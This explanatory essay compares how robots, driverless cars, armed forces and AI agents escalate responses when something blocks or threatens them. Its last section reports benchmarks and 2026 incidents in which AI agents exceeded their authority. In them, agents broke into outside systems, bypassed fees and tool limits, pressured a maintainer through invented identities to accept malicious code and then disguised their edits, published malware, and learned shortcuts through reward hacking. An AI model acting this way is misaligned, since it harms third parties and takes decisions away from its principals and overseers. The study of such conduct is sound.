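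RSS can also make a car brake too readily. According to the 2022 introduction to the rules, the required responses may be "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel. One remedy is to ignore very short violations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) counts a situation as dangerous only if the violation lasts for a set time. That is reasonable for classifying test scenarios, but in a moving car it would delay the response, as Uber's one-second delay did, though for less time. As with other false alarms, easing off the accelerator early would work better.

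### How a machine stops, and who restarts it

Robot makers divide stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Universal Robots' *Glossary* describe them for the company's own arms:

| Category | What the robot does | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once; each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path | Off |
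| 1 | Brakes under control along its path, then cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | Brakes under control and holds its position | On |

A robot makes a protective stop automatically when a sensor, such as a light curtain, detects someone. Universal Robots' arms do this with a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button. An emergency stop must end with the power off, so category 2 is not allowed. ABB, another robot maker, specifies that an emergency stop overrides every other control.

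Robot makers tell their customers not to use the emergency button as a substitute for protective stops. In the separation example, the person has less than half a second to press the button and may have both hands full.

After an emergency stop, only a person can restart the robot. On ABB's robots this takes two actions, resetting the button and then pressing "Motors On". After a protective stop, the robot may restart by itself or wait for a manual reset, depending on how the engineer set it up. An automatic restart is sensible only if the sensors can confirm that the workspace is empty. A light curtain detects people crossing it, but someone who has walked through and is kneeling behind the robot no longer breaks a beam. In that layout, a person who can see the whole workspace should do the reset.

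Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes how a user can restart an arm after a protective stop by nudging it. This works only inside a designated zone and with the function switched on. It is convenient for a worker who handles the arm all day, but an accidental bump from an elbow can also restart the arm. A nudge would therefore be a poor way to give permission where strangers can reach the robot.

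### Machines that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is a safe last step for an arm bolted to the floor with brakes on its joints, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. In a report on standards for humanoid robots, IEEE (2025) points out that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still.

A falling robot can hit a person much harder than the force limits allow. If it topples from upright like a stiff rod 1.7 metres tall, its head reaches the ground at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second, which is more than twenty times the contact speed calculated for the heavier arm. It can also land on anyone within 1.7 metres, so an engineer applying the separation formula would have to add the length of the fall to the separation distance.

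A better sequence of responses for a balancing robot would begin with a category 2 stop, in which it stands still under power. If the stop has to last, or a fault is developing, the robot would sit or kneel before cutting the power. This sequence doesn't help if the power fails, or if the fault is in the software that keeps the robot balanced. A bystander who presses the emergency stop button may also cause a fall, so the button would need to trigger a controlled descent wherever one is still possible.

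There is no finished international standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover them, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication before 2028 seems unlikely. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a walking robot in a shop or on a pavement will need other rules even after ISO finishes the standard.

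### Cars that stop in the wrong place

A stopped car can block other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted together in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. San Francisco's transport agency has reported driverless cars blocking buses, trams and fire stations. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it out of the way by hand.

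Tandon and colleagues chose these cases because stopping went wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it does. They do show that stopping can harm people whom the car's software may not account for, such as a patient several streets away.

A driverless car in trouble usually tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky condition available at the time and may still be unsafe. The new UN rules for driverless cars use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

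The right place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. In *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body BSI says a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

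The choice should also depend on how long the car will have to wait for help. Suppose each minute in a live lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone gets hurt, each minute on the shoulder carries a tenth of that, and driving to the shoulder with a damaged sensor carries a one-off chance of 5 in 10,000. Moving then reduces the risk by 0.9 in 10,000 for each minute of waiting, so it is safer overall if help is more than about five and a half minutes away. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own.

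The balance can also change after the car has stopped. Blocking a lane can be harmless at first but very harmful once a fire engine arrives. A response ladder for cars therefore needs a step after "stop" for a car that is in the way, with a check that moving is safe. The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows why this check is essential, since the car did much of its harm by moving off after it had stopped.

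### Who lets a stopped car move

Driverless car companies employ remote operators to decide whether a stopped car can move again. Kröger and Brettin found that regulators describe in some detail how a car should reach a minimal risk condition, but say little about how it should leave one. Under EU law, the car may leave only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. ISO's standard for these manoeuvres is stricter and always requires human involvement in restarting. Under the German rules, the operator either approves a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggests another. In Switzerland, if a car cannot move off by itself, only a driver on the spot may drive it away.

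The ISO version is safer for a single car because a fault that caused the stop may also have damaged the self-check. But it makes every restart depend on someone being free to help, and people weren't always free during San Francisco's power cut. A reasonable compromise would let the car restart on its own if it can verify that the cause, such as a hailstorm, has passed, but require a person after a collision or an unexplained fault.

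The operator's job is also difficult. After a long quiet period, the operator has to understand remotely what is happening inside and around a car, find out why it stopped, and plan its way back into traffic, perhaps while supervising other cars. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are "rather likely", although experience should reduce them. Their list of nearly 30 reasons for stopping includes a lost radio connection, which also cuts off the operator. A car that stops for that reason must be able to choose a tolerable stopping place by itself, or let someone nearby move it.

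Under proposed UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, driverless cars should respond to officials, such as police officers and firefighters, who tell them to pull over, give way or move out of the way. Manufacturers may meet this expectation by using a remote operator or letting the official drive. The car still has to recognise the official or give them a quick way to reach the operator. Tandon and colleagues regard recognising human authority as a major gap in current systems.

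### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the rules were not yet in force in early December. They take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the governments object.

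The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the rules through its own national process, but can decline in writing.

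The draft rules cover several of the problems above. According to Consumer Reports' summary (2026), a driverless car must react properly to emergency vehicles, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, and be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports objects that this last standard is not enough without a way to measure it. The phrase "good seamanship" in the rules for ships has the same weakness.

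Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the regulation's drafters relied more on audits, manufacturers' documented safety arguments and reports from the road than on tests with a pass mark. This makes sense for situations too varied to list in advance, but the reports need to include stops that cause harm. In April, SAE, the engineering body behind the standard definitions of automated driving, pointed out a gap in the reporting rules, in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers have to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. They don't have to report under that heading a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, such as across the doors of a fire station, and the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place.

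## How armed forces warn and use force against unidentified parties

Driverless cars and robot arms protect people mainly by slowing down and stopping. A soldier at a checkpoint can also warn an approaching driver, disable the car or kill the driver. Armed forces use rules of engagement to define when their members may take these steps. They call moving from milder steps to more severe ones "escalation of force".

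### Rules of engagement

Governments or senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which state when and within what limits military forces may act. Most countries keep theirs secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified menu of rules that any country can adapt for training or operations. The US standing rules date from 2005, and the *Rules of Engagement* chapter of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* reprints the public parts.

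The two sets of rules have opposite defaults for actions they don't mention. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander has no authority to take such an action except in self-defence, whereas under the US rules a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or someone has restricted it. Anyone writing a response ladder has to choose between these defaults, and the Sanremo one is much safer for a machine because designers can't restrict an action they never thought of.

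A senior commander can also reserve a rule, so that troops may use it only after that commander approves. This works like the "who may authorise it" column in the delivery robot's table.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Soldiers may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so it can justify shooting before anyone has attacked. The US definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, that would impede the troops' mission. Under these rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, which leaves a lot to the soldier's judgement.

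Cole and colleagues break hostile intent into capability and intention, and require a reasonable belief based on the facts known at the time. Soldiers can sometimes observe capability directly, but they have to infer intention. Their handbook lists conduct that may reveal it, such as aiming a weapon or failing to respond to a warning, but cautions that no checklist is conclusive. A warning therefore also tests intent, but only if the other party can understand it.

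Once a government has declared an enemy force hostile, its troops may attack members of that force because they belong to it, without evidence from their conduct. An unidentified party can't be treated this way, so troops can judge it only by its conduct.

### The steps at a checkpoint

In simplified form, the response ladder for a car approaching a checkpoint looks like this:

| Step | Purpose | What must be true first |
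|---|---|---|
| Signs and barriers | Tell every driver to slow down, and leave room to do it | Nothing: they are always in place |
| Signals, such as lights and loudspeakers | Get a driver's attention | The car has not slowed down |
| Explicit warnings, including warning shots if the rules allow them | Make clear that force may follow | The driver has not responded, and there is still time |
| Disabling fire | Stop the car | Soldiers reasonably believe an attack is imminent, and milder steps have failed or would fail |
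| Lethal force | Stop the attack | An attack is imminent or under way, and nothing milder would stop it |

The early steps give an innocent driver the chance to stop, and they give the soldiers information. *Rules of Engagement* describes escalation of force partly as a "threat assessment process", because a driver's reaction to signs and signals is a clue to their intent. The US Army's 2007 *Escalation of Force Handbook* (Handbook 07-21) collects lessons from using such procedures.

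Troops may use force in self-defence only while the hostile act or hostile intent continues, so they may no longer shoot if the car stops and the threat is over.

Soldiers do not have to work through every step. Cole and colleagues require graduated force "when time and circumstances permit", so a soldier under fire need not start with a loudspeaker warning. They allow force in self-defence if peaceful alternatives have been exhausted, are unavailable, or would not be enough. This is a well-drafted necessity test because it requires soldiers to consider the milder steps but not to try each one.

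### Why some police forces dropped fixed ladders

Many American police forces have used a more rigid ladder, the use-of-force continuum, which matches each level of resistance to a permitted level of force. Passive resistance might permit pushing and grabbing, while active aggression might permit a Taser, a baton or pepper spray. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2020), by eleven police leadership and labour organisations, strongly discourages continuums because people often take them to mean that an officer must work through every option in order, even when facing a deadly threat.

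The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) worries about nearly the opposite, that a continuum leads officers to escalate. An officer who meets a suicidal person with a knife may reason that the knife calls for a Taser, and that a gun is justified if the Taser fails. PERF prefers a cycle in which officers collect information, assess the threat, check their powers, choose an option, act and reassess. Cathy Lanier, then Washington's police chief, gave the example of a traffic stop that turns tense. If there is no immediate threat to the public, the officer can step back, get a warrant and make the arrest later.

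A ladder can avoid both problems if every severe step has its own condition about the threat. A deadly attack on an officer then meets the condition for the top step at once. A Taser's failure does not by itself meet the condition for a more severe step, because it isn't evidence that the person has become more dangerous.

The steps may also be in the wrong order. In *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced*, Mourtgos, Adams and Baty analysed more than 700 uses of non-lethal force at one large police agency in 2018. They scored each type of force by the level of resistance officers met when they used it. Pepper spray scored below pushing, punching and kicking, and physical force, batons and Tasers had nearly the same scores, which contradicted the agency's own continuum. The scores show when officers chose each type of force, not how badly it hurt people, so a better ranking would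 require comparing injuries.

The eleven organisations instead want officers to follow the legal standard that force must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. This standard may suit trained people, but it is as hard to program as "good seamanship". It is also less strict than necessity because, according to the discussion paper, the US Supreme Court does not require officers to use the minimum force.

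Some of the policy's limits are easier to program. Officers should not use deadly force against someone who threatens only property. They may fire a warning shot only if deadly force is already justified, whereas the checkpoint ladder places warning shots below lethal force. The police rule is stricter because a warning shot can kill. When a mild step can easily become a severe one, the conditions for taking it should account for the severe outcome.

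### Three legal meanings of proportionality

Lawyers use "proportionality" in three different senses, and one patrol may have to apply all of them.

In self-defence, proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the threat. Under the US standing rules, soldiers may respond with more force than the attacker used, but its nature, duration and scope "should not exceed what is required". This limit is closer to the necessity test for response ladders than to weighing one harm against another.

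In armed conflict, proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm to the enemy fighters under attack does not count. Both the Sanremo handbook and the US rules warn against confusing this test with the proportionality test for self-defence.

In law enforcement, proportionality sets a maximum level of force. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime explains that this maximum depends on the threat a person poses and on the offence. Police must also use force only as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes these rules as more restrictive than those for fighting an enemy.

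Suppose that, during an armed conflict, a man drives through a checkpoint without stopping and speeds away down an empty road. The soldiers recognise him as an enemy fighter delivering ammunition. He is alone and has not attacked anyone.

| Type of proportionality | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | How much force is needed to end the threat to the soldiers? | None, because he is driving away |
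| Attack in armed conflict | Would the harm to civilians be excessive for the military advantage? | No civilians are at risk, so lethal force passes |
| Law enforcement | How much force do the threat and the offence justify? | Enough to stop and arrest him, but not lethal force unless his escape would put lives in imminent danger |

If a driver carrying ammunition has his two children in the car, an attack may be disproportionate, because the soldiers would expect to kill two civilians to stop one load of ammunition. If he turns round and drives at the soldiers, the rules on self-defence and law enforcement can both permit lethal force.

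The soldiers in this example know who the driver is. If they did not, they could not attack him as a fighter, because the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats a person as a civilian when there is doubt. Rules for unidentified parties therefore have to rely mainly on self-defence and law enforcement. An instruction to a machine to "respond proportionately" is incomplete unless it specifies which test of proportionality applies.

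### Checkpoints in Iraq

US soldiers in Iraq had good reason to fear suicide car bombs, but most of the drivers who alarmed them were harmless. A military intelligence source told Reuters that fewer than 2% of about 4,000 escalation-of-force incidents in 2005 involved a real threat, though Reuters could not confirm either figure (Macdonald, 2006).

According to the military's own figures, US troops killed about seven civilians a week in 2005, or some 350 over the year. In March 2006, Stars and Stripes (2006), a newspaper for the US armed forces, reported a military count of more than 600 incidents, more than 30 deaths and more than 60 injuries over eight weeks. By June, according to Macdonald, deaths had fallen to one a week.

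| Period | Incidents a week | Civilian deaths a week | Deaths per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | About 77 (unconfirmed) | 7 | 9 |
| Early 2006 | About 75 | 4 | 5 |
| June 2006 | About 50 | 1 | 2 |

Incidents fell by about a third and deaths by about 85%, so most of the drop in deaths came from fewer deaths per incident. However, the June incident figure covers only one week.

Leaked US military records give slightly different totals. Truthout reports that they list nearly 300 civilian deaths in 2005, up from 22 in 2004. Across the whole period, they list 832 people killed at checkpoints and near convoys, including Iraqi soldiers and police, but only 120 insurgents killed in checkpoint incidents.

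Many warnings were hard to understand. Soldiers shouted at drivers, but as Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking US commander in Iraq, told Stars and Stripes, "Most kids can't speak Arabic." Some warning shots ricocheted or went astray and hit people. A distracted mother with a car full of children could drive erratically enough to look like an attacker. A junior gunner usually had to decide whether to fire, and had very little time to do it.

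A warning that many innocent people miss is also poor evidence. Suppose soldiers signal to 1,000 drivers, 20 of whom are attackers, and every attacker ignores the signal. The result depends on the other 980:

| Innocent drivers who miss or misunderstand the signal | Share of non-responding drivers who are attackers |
|---|---|
| 1% | About two in three |
| 10% | About one in six |
| 50% | About one in 25 |

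If one driver in 50 is an attacker and half of the innocent drivers don't understand the signal to stop, a driver who fails to stop has only about a one in 25 chance of being an attacker, which is far too low to justify shooting. Soldiers learn little by repeating the signal in the same form, because a driver who doesn't understand English won't understand a repeated shout. They learn more by using a different kind of signal, such as a barrier or a light.

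The US military knew of some remedies by 2003, when, according to Human Rights Watch (2005), a senior officer named signs and barriers to slow vehicles as a lesson of the war. In 2005, a military investigation found that one checkpoint unit had never been trained in the proper procedures and was using informal ones handed down from earlier units.

In 2006 commanders began investigating every serious casualty. They issued lasers to catch drivers' attention, worked on teaching Iraqis how to behave near convoys, and trained soldiers to recognise innocent explanations for strange driving. Chiarelli said he was not trying to change the rules of engagement. If so, deaths fell without a change in the conditions for lethal force, and the gains came from the milder steps and training. Because several changes happened together, the figures can't show which worked best.

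The soldiers were also in real danger. Chiarelli described a gunner near Fallujah who fired on an approaching vehicle that turned out to be full of explosives, and said many people would have died if the gunner had not fired. Better signs would help soldiers distinguish such a driver from the others, but a rule requiring them to complete every warning before firing could have gotten them killed.

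### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter.

The crew had sent repeated radio warnings, most of them on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. Others went out on the civil distress frequency but addressed the aircraft by its course and speed, and the pilots may not have realised the calls were for them. The airliner did not reply or turn away, which made it look more threatening to the crew. As at the checkpoints, the crew treated silence as evidence of intent without knowing whether anyone had understood the warning.

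The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's automated Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and using a civilian transponder code. Crew members, however, reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, and the inquiry found that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, instead blames Aegis for identifying the airliner as a fighter.

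The case is therefore better evidence that people under pressure can misread correct data than that machines misidentify targets, which it suggests only weakly. It also supports having a machine check the facts behind a decision to fire, because an automatic alert that the aircraft was climbing could have contradicted the crew's reports.

### Three objects over North America

On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, had adjusted its radar settings to detect smaller and slower objects, and began to find more of them. Between 10 and 12 February, US fighters shot down three of these objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron.

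Nobody knew what the objects were. Officials said the objects were shot down mainly because they were drifting at heights where they might endanger civilian aircraft, not because they had shown hostile intent. On 16 February President Biden said they were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or researchers.

Warnings are useless against an object with no crew unless someone can reach its owner, and forces can't infer its purpose from its failure to respond. The middle steps of the checkpoint procedure therefore don't work on such an object. Forces can take other mild steps instead, such as keeping aircraft away from it and asking weather services and balloon clubs whether it is theirs. Biden called for a better inventory of unmanned objects in the air, which would make the ownership check faster.

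If Biden's description was right, the shootdowns were an overreaction, although they harmed nobody and cost little beyond some expensive missiles. The change to the radar settings had made the radar more sensitive, so it picked up more objects. Most of the additional objects detected this way will be harmless, as with unclassified objects on a road, so greater sensitivity is a reason to require more evidence before firing.

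### Letting machines take the later steps

US policy does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided that humans supervise them and they target equipment, not people. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further instructions from its operator.

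The exemption reflects the strongest argument for automation, which is speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring them to approve each shot could leave the ship undefended. A missile also has no one on board, so shooting at one by mistake is less serious than shooting at a car by mistake. But the system still has to distinguish missiles from aircraft with people in them.

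However, The Forge argues that automated and autonomous weapons make conflicts more likely to escalate. Leaders may take greater risks when their own people are not in danger, an opponent may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, and machines may act too quickly for people to restrain them.

The evidence on whether drones encourage risk-taking is mixed. In 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel then struck more targets before Russia intervened. The Forge argues that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft. But it also cites war games by the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. So drones may make the first clash more likely but each later response milder.

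The argument about speed is plausible but has less evidence behind it, because people made the decisions in the essay's drone cases. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. US forces carried out cyberattacks instead. This case shows that a delay can be valuable, but it doesn't show how two autonomous systems would behave.

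The delay could disappear if two automated systems keep triggering each other, like the fictional drone fleets with programmed red lines. Suppose each has a five-step ladder and takes a second to respond. Both reach the top step in ten seconds, so an operator who only monitors them and needs two minutes to understand the situation can't intervene in time. If both systems need human approval for the last step, they stop at the fourth and wait. Waiting helps only if the fourth step is mild enough to maintain safely and both ladders have a rule for stepping back down.

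Human approval can also become a formality. The Forge describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting that some advanced military systems had error rates of up to 10% and that human supervisors missed many of the errors. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion has little to check. At a checkpoint, the operator would also need to know which warnings the driver received, whether the driver could have understood them, and what else could explain the driver's behaviour.

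A machine has a clear advantage over the gunner in Iraq because it can wait. The gunner may die if the car contains a bomb, whereas a bomb at an unmanned barrier with nobody nearby would destroy only equipment. This removes most of the case for letting the machine shoot, since the police policy rules out deadly force to protect property alone. The same reasoning bears on whether a software agent, which has no body to defend, should have any steps that harm others. At a checkpoint, it makes sense for machines to take over the signs, signals and barriers so that soldiers can stay far enough away that they seldom have to decide whether to fire.

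## What AI agents do when something blocks them

When something blocks an AI agent, usually only its task is at stake. But in 2026 some agents took steps that could harm other people, and researchers measured how often agents exceed their authority in less dramatic ways.

### Locks, fees and refusals

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to update the quarterly figures in a shared spreadsheet. The agent may not have permission to edit the file. The exchange rates it needs may be on a paid site. An unknown process may have locked the file. A second agent may keep overwriting the new figures, or the finance director may tell the agent to leave them alone.

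A wall stops a car whatever the car's software decides, but an AI agent can often get past what blocks it. It may be able to break the lock on a file, or find and use a colleague's password. But it lacks the authority to do so, and often doesn't know what would happen next. Breaking a lock left behind by a crashed program harms nobody, but the agent would see the same lock if a colleague had the file open, and breaking it then could destroy an afternoon's work.

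The director's refusal is easier to interpret because the agent knows who is blocking it and what they want. The only open question is whether the director can overrule the sales manager, which the agent has no authority to decide.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that tests whether agents stay within what their principal asked for. The set consists of 44 documented cases in which a real agent overstepped, and variations on those cases.

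Each task has a "contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the results that count as completing it, and the actions that go beyond it. For the spreadsheet, the instruction might be to update the figures, and breaking another user's lock would go beyond it. The test environment doesn't block such actions, so only the agent's own restraint prevents them. An AI model then judges separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overstepped. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 of the judgements about overstepping.

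The researchers ran four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst.

| Comparison | Overstepped | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
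| Direct harm from overstepping | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure to overstep | Planted by an attacker: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The average for reasoning effort hides two opposite changes. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less often (13.9% of runs, down from 17.0%) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more often (19.6%, up from 16.2%). A designer can't assume that an agent will respect its limits better if it thinks longer.

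The comparison between more and less harmful actions matters most for proportionality. An agent that weighed harm should overstep much less often when the action would leak someone's medical records than when it would tidy an inbox. The measured difference is small and could be due to chance.

Agents that consulted their principal overstepped less, but this is only a correlation. A cautious model may both ask more questions and overstep less. The simulated principal also answered every question promptly and refused anything out of bounds, whereas a busy manager might take an hour to reply or approve a request without reading it.

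The comparison also depends on when the agent asked. In 313 runs the agent both consulted the principal and overstepped, and in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overstepped. If questions count as consultation only when they came early enough to prevent the first unauthorised action, agents overstepped in about 5% of the runs where they consulted and about 25% of the runs where they did not. This count exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its first move is counted as not consulting even though it had no chance to ask.

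None of these figures is specific to blocked agents. Two of the benchmark's 14 kinds of pressure resemble a block. In one, a service enforces a proper route that takes more steps than an available shortcut. In the other, someone without authority argues that an out-of-bounds action is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues publish rates only for ordinary pressures as a group and malicious pressures as a group. Every task also leaves a proper route open, so agents are never completely blocked.

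The 19.2% figure is not a good estimate for everyday work either, because every task in the benchmark was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped. The researchers nonetheless suggest that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The runs were also short, limited to five minutes and 35 steps.

Overstepping seems to depend heavily on the task. Each configuration attempted 30 tasks three times. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, about 47% of the sets of three would include at least one overstep. The actual share was 24%, so a given configuration tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. A company deploying an agent should therefore be able to find many of the tasks that cause trouble with a few repeated trials.

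Some agents also kept trying until they ran out of steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs. In one run, the user asked it to find a target figure in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and still didn't finish.

### Agents that notice too late

When an obstruction leaves no proper way to finish, an agent should stop or ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents recognise this. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other is the same except for one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a failing tool, a missing tool, or two contradictory records.

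An agent gets a pair right only if it acts in the first task and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is reckless, because failing to act in the first task also counts against it.

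The most relevant failure is what the researchers call post-hoc abstention, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then reports that it can't continue. In their example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels first, finds no suitable seat, and reports the problem to a traveller who now has no flight. The agent could have checked the next flight first, with almost no effort and without changing any booking.

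A grader that read only the agent's last message might count this as a sensible refusal, so Liu and colleagues also check the log of the agent's actions. Several of the models they tested are older than those in AuthorizationBench, so the exact scores may be out of date. But models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back, so newer, more capable models will not necessarily have improved at this.

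### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used invented online identities to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The attempt failed because a human reviewer still refused the change.

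UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

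One agent can also help another over-respond. In these tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Limiting how far a single agent may go will not contain this, because the second agent starts where the first stopped.

According to The Record, the main difference from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed earlier is that this agent mainly targeted people, not computer systems. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four of its own incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In three of the four, the obstruction is easy to identify:

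| Model | What stood in the way | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and its command to quit failed | Broke into an outside party's machine and read someone's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the data it needed on the intended target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
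| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed a phone number to register for an email address, and the number cost money | Looked for ways to pay, then found a free alternative and published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |

The first case is the most useful for someone writing a response ladder. The model first tried to quit, which was sensible, and it tried seven more times during the run. Because the harness didn't let it stop, it had no mild way to end the task. It should still have done nothing instead of breaking into a stranger's machine, but the people who built the exercise had removed the easiest safe response.

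In the fourth incident, an internal research model broke into an outside party's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. When Anthropic restarted the same model from just before that moment, it backed off only about one time in twenty, so the original stop offers little reassurance.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

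A fee is a good test of restraint because the agent knows what the obstruction is and what would remove it. The principal could pay or decide that the data isn't worth the price. An agent that bypasses the fee takes that decision away from the principal and deprives the site of the money.

### Why agents over-respond

Anthropic attributes its incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. These terms describe the behaviour well but don't explain what causes it.

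Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success. If a fault makes a task impossible but a forbidden shortcut still earns the reward, the model learns to take the shortcut. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged this kind of cheating, then gave it a simulated task that it could not complete honestly. The model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight standard Claude models never did.

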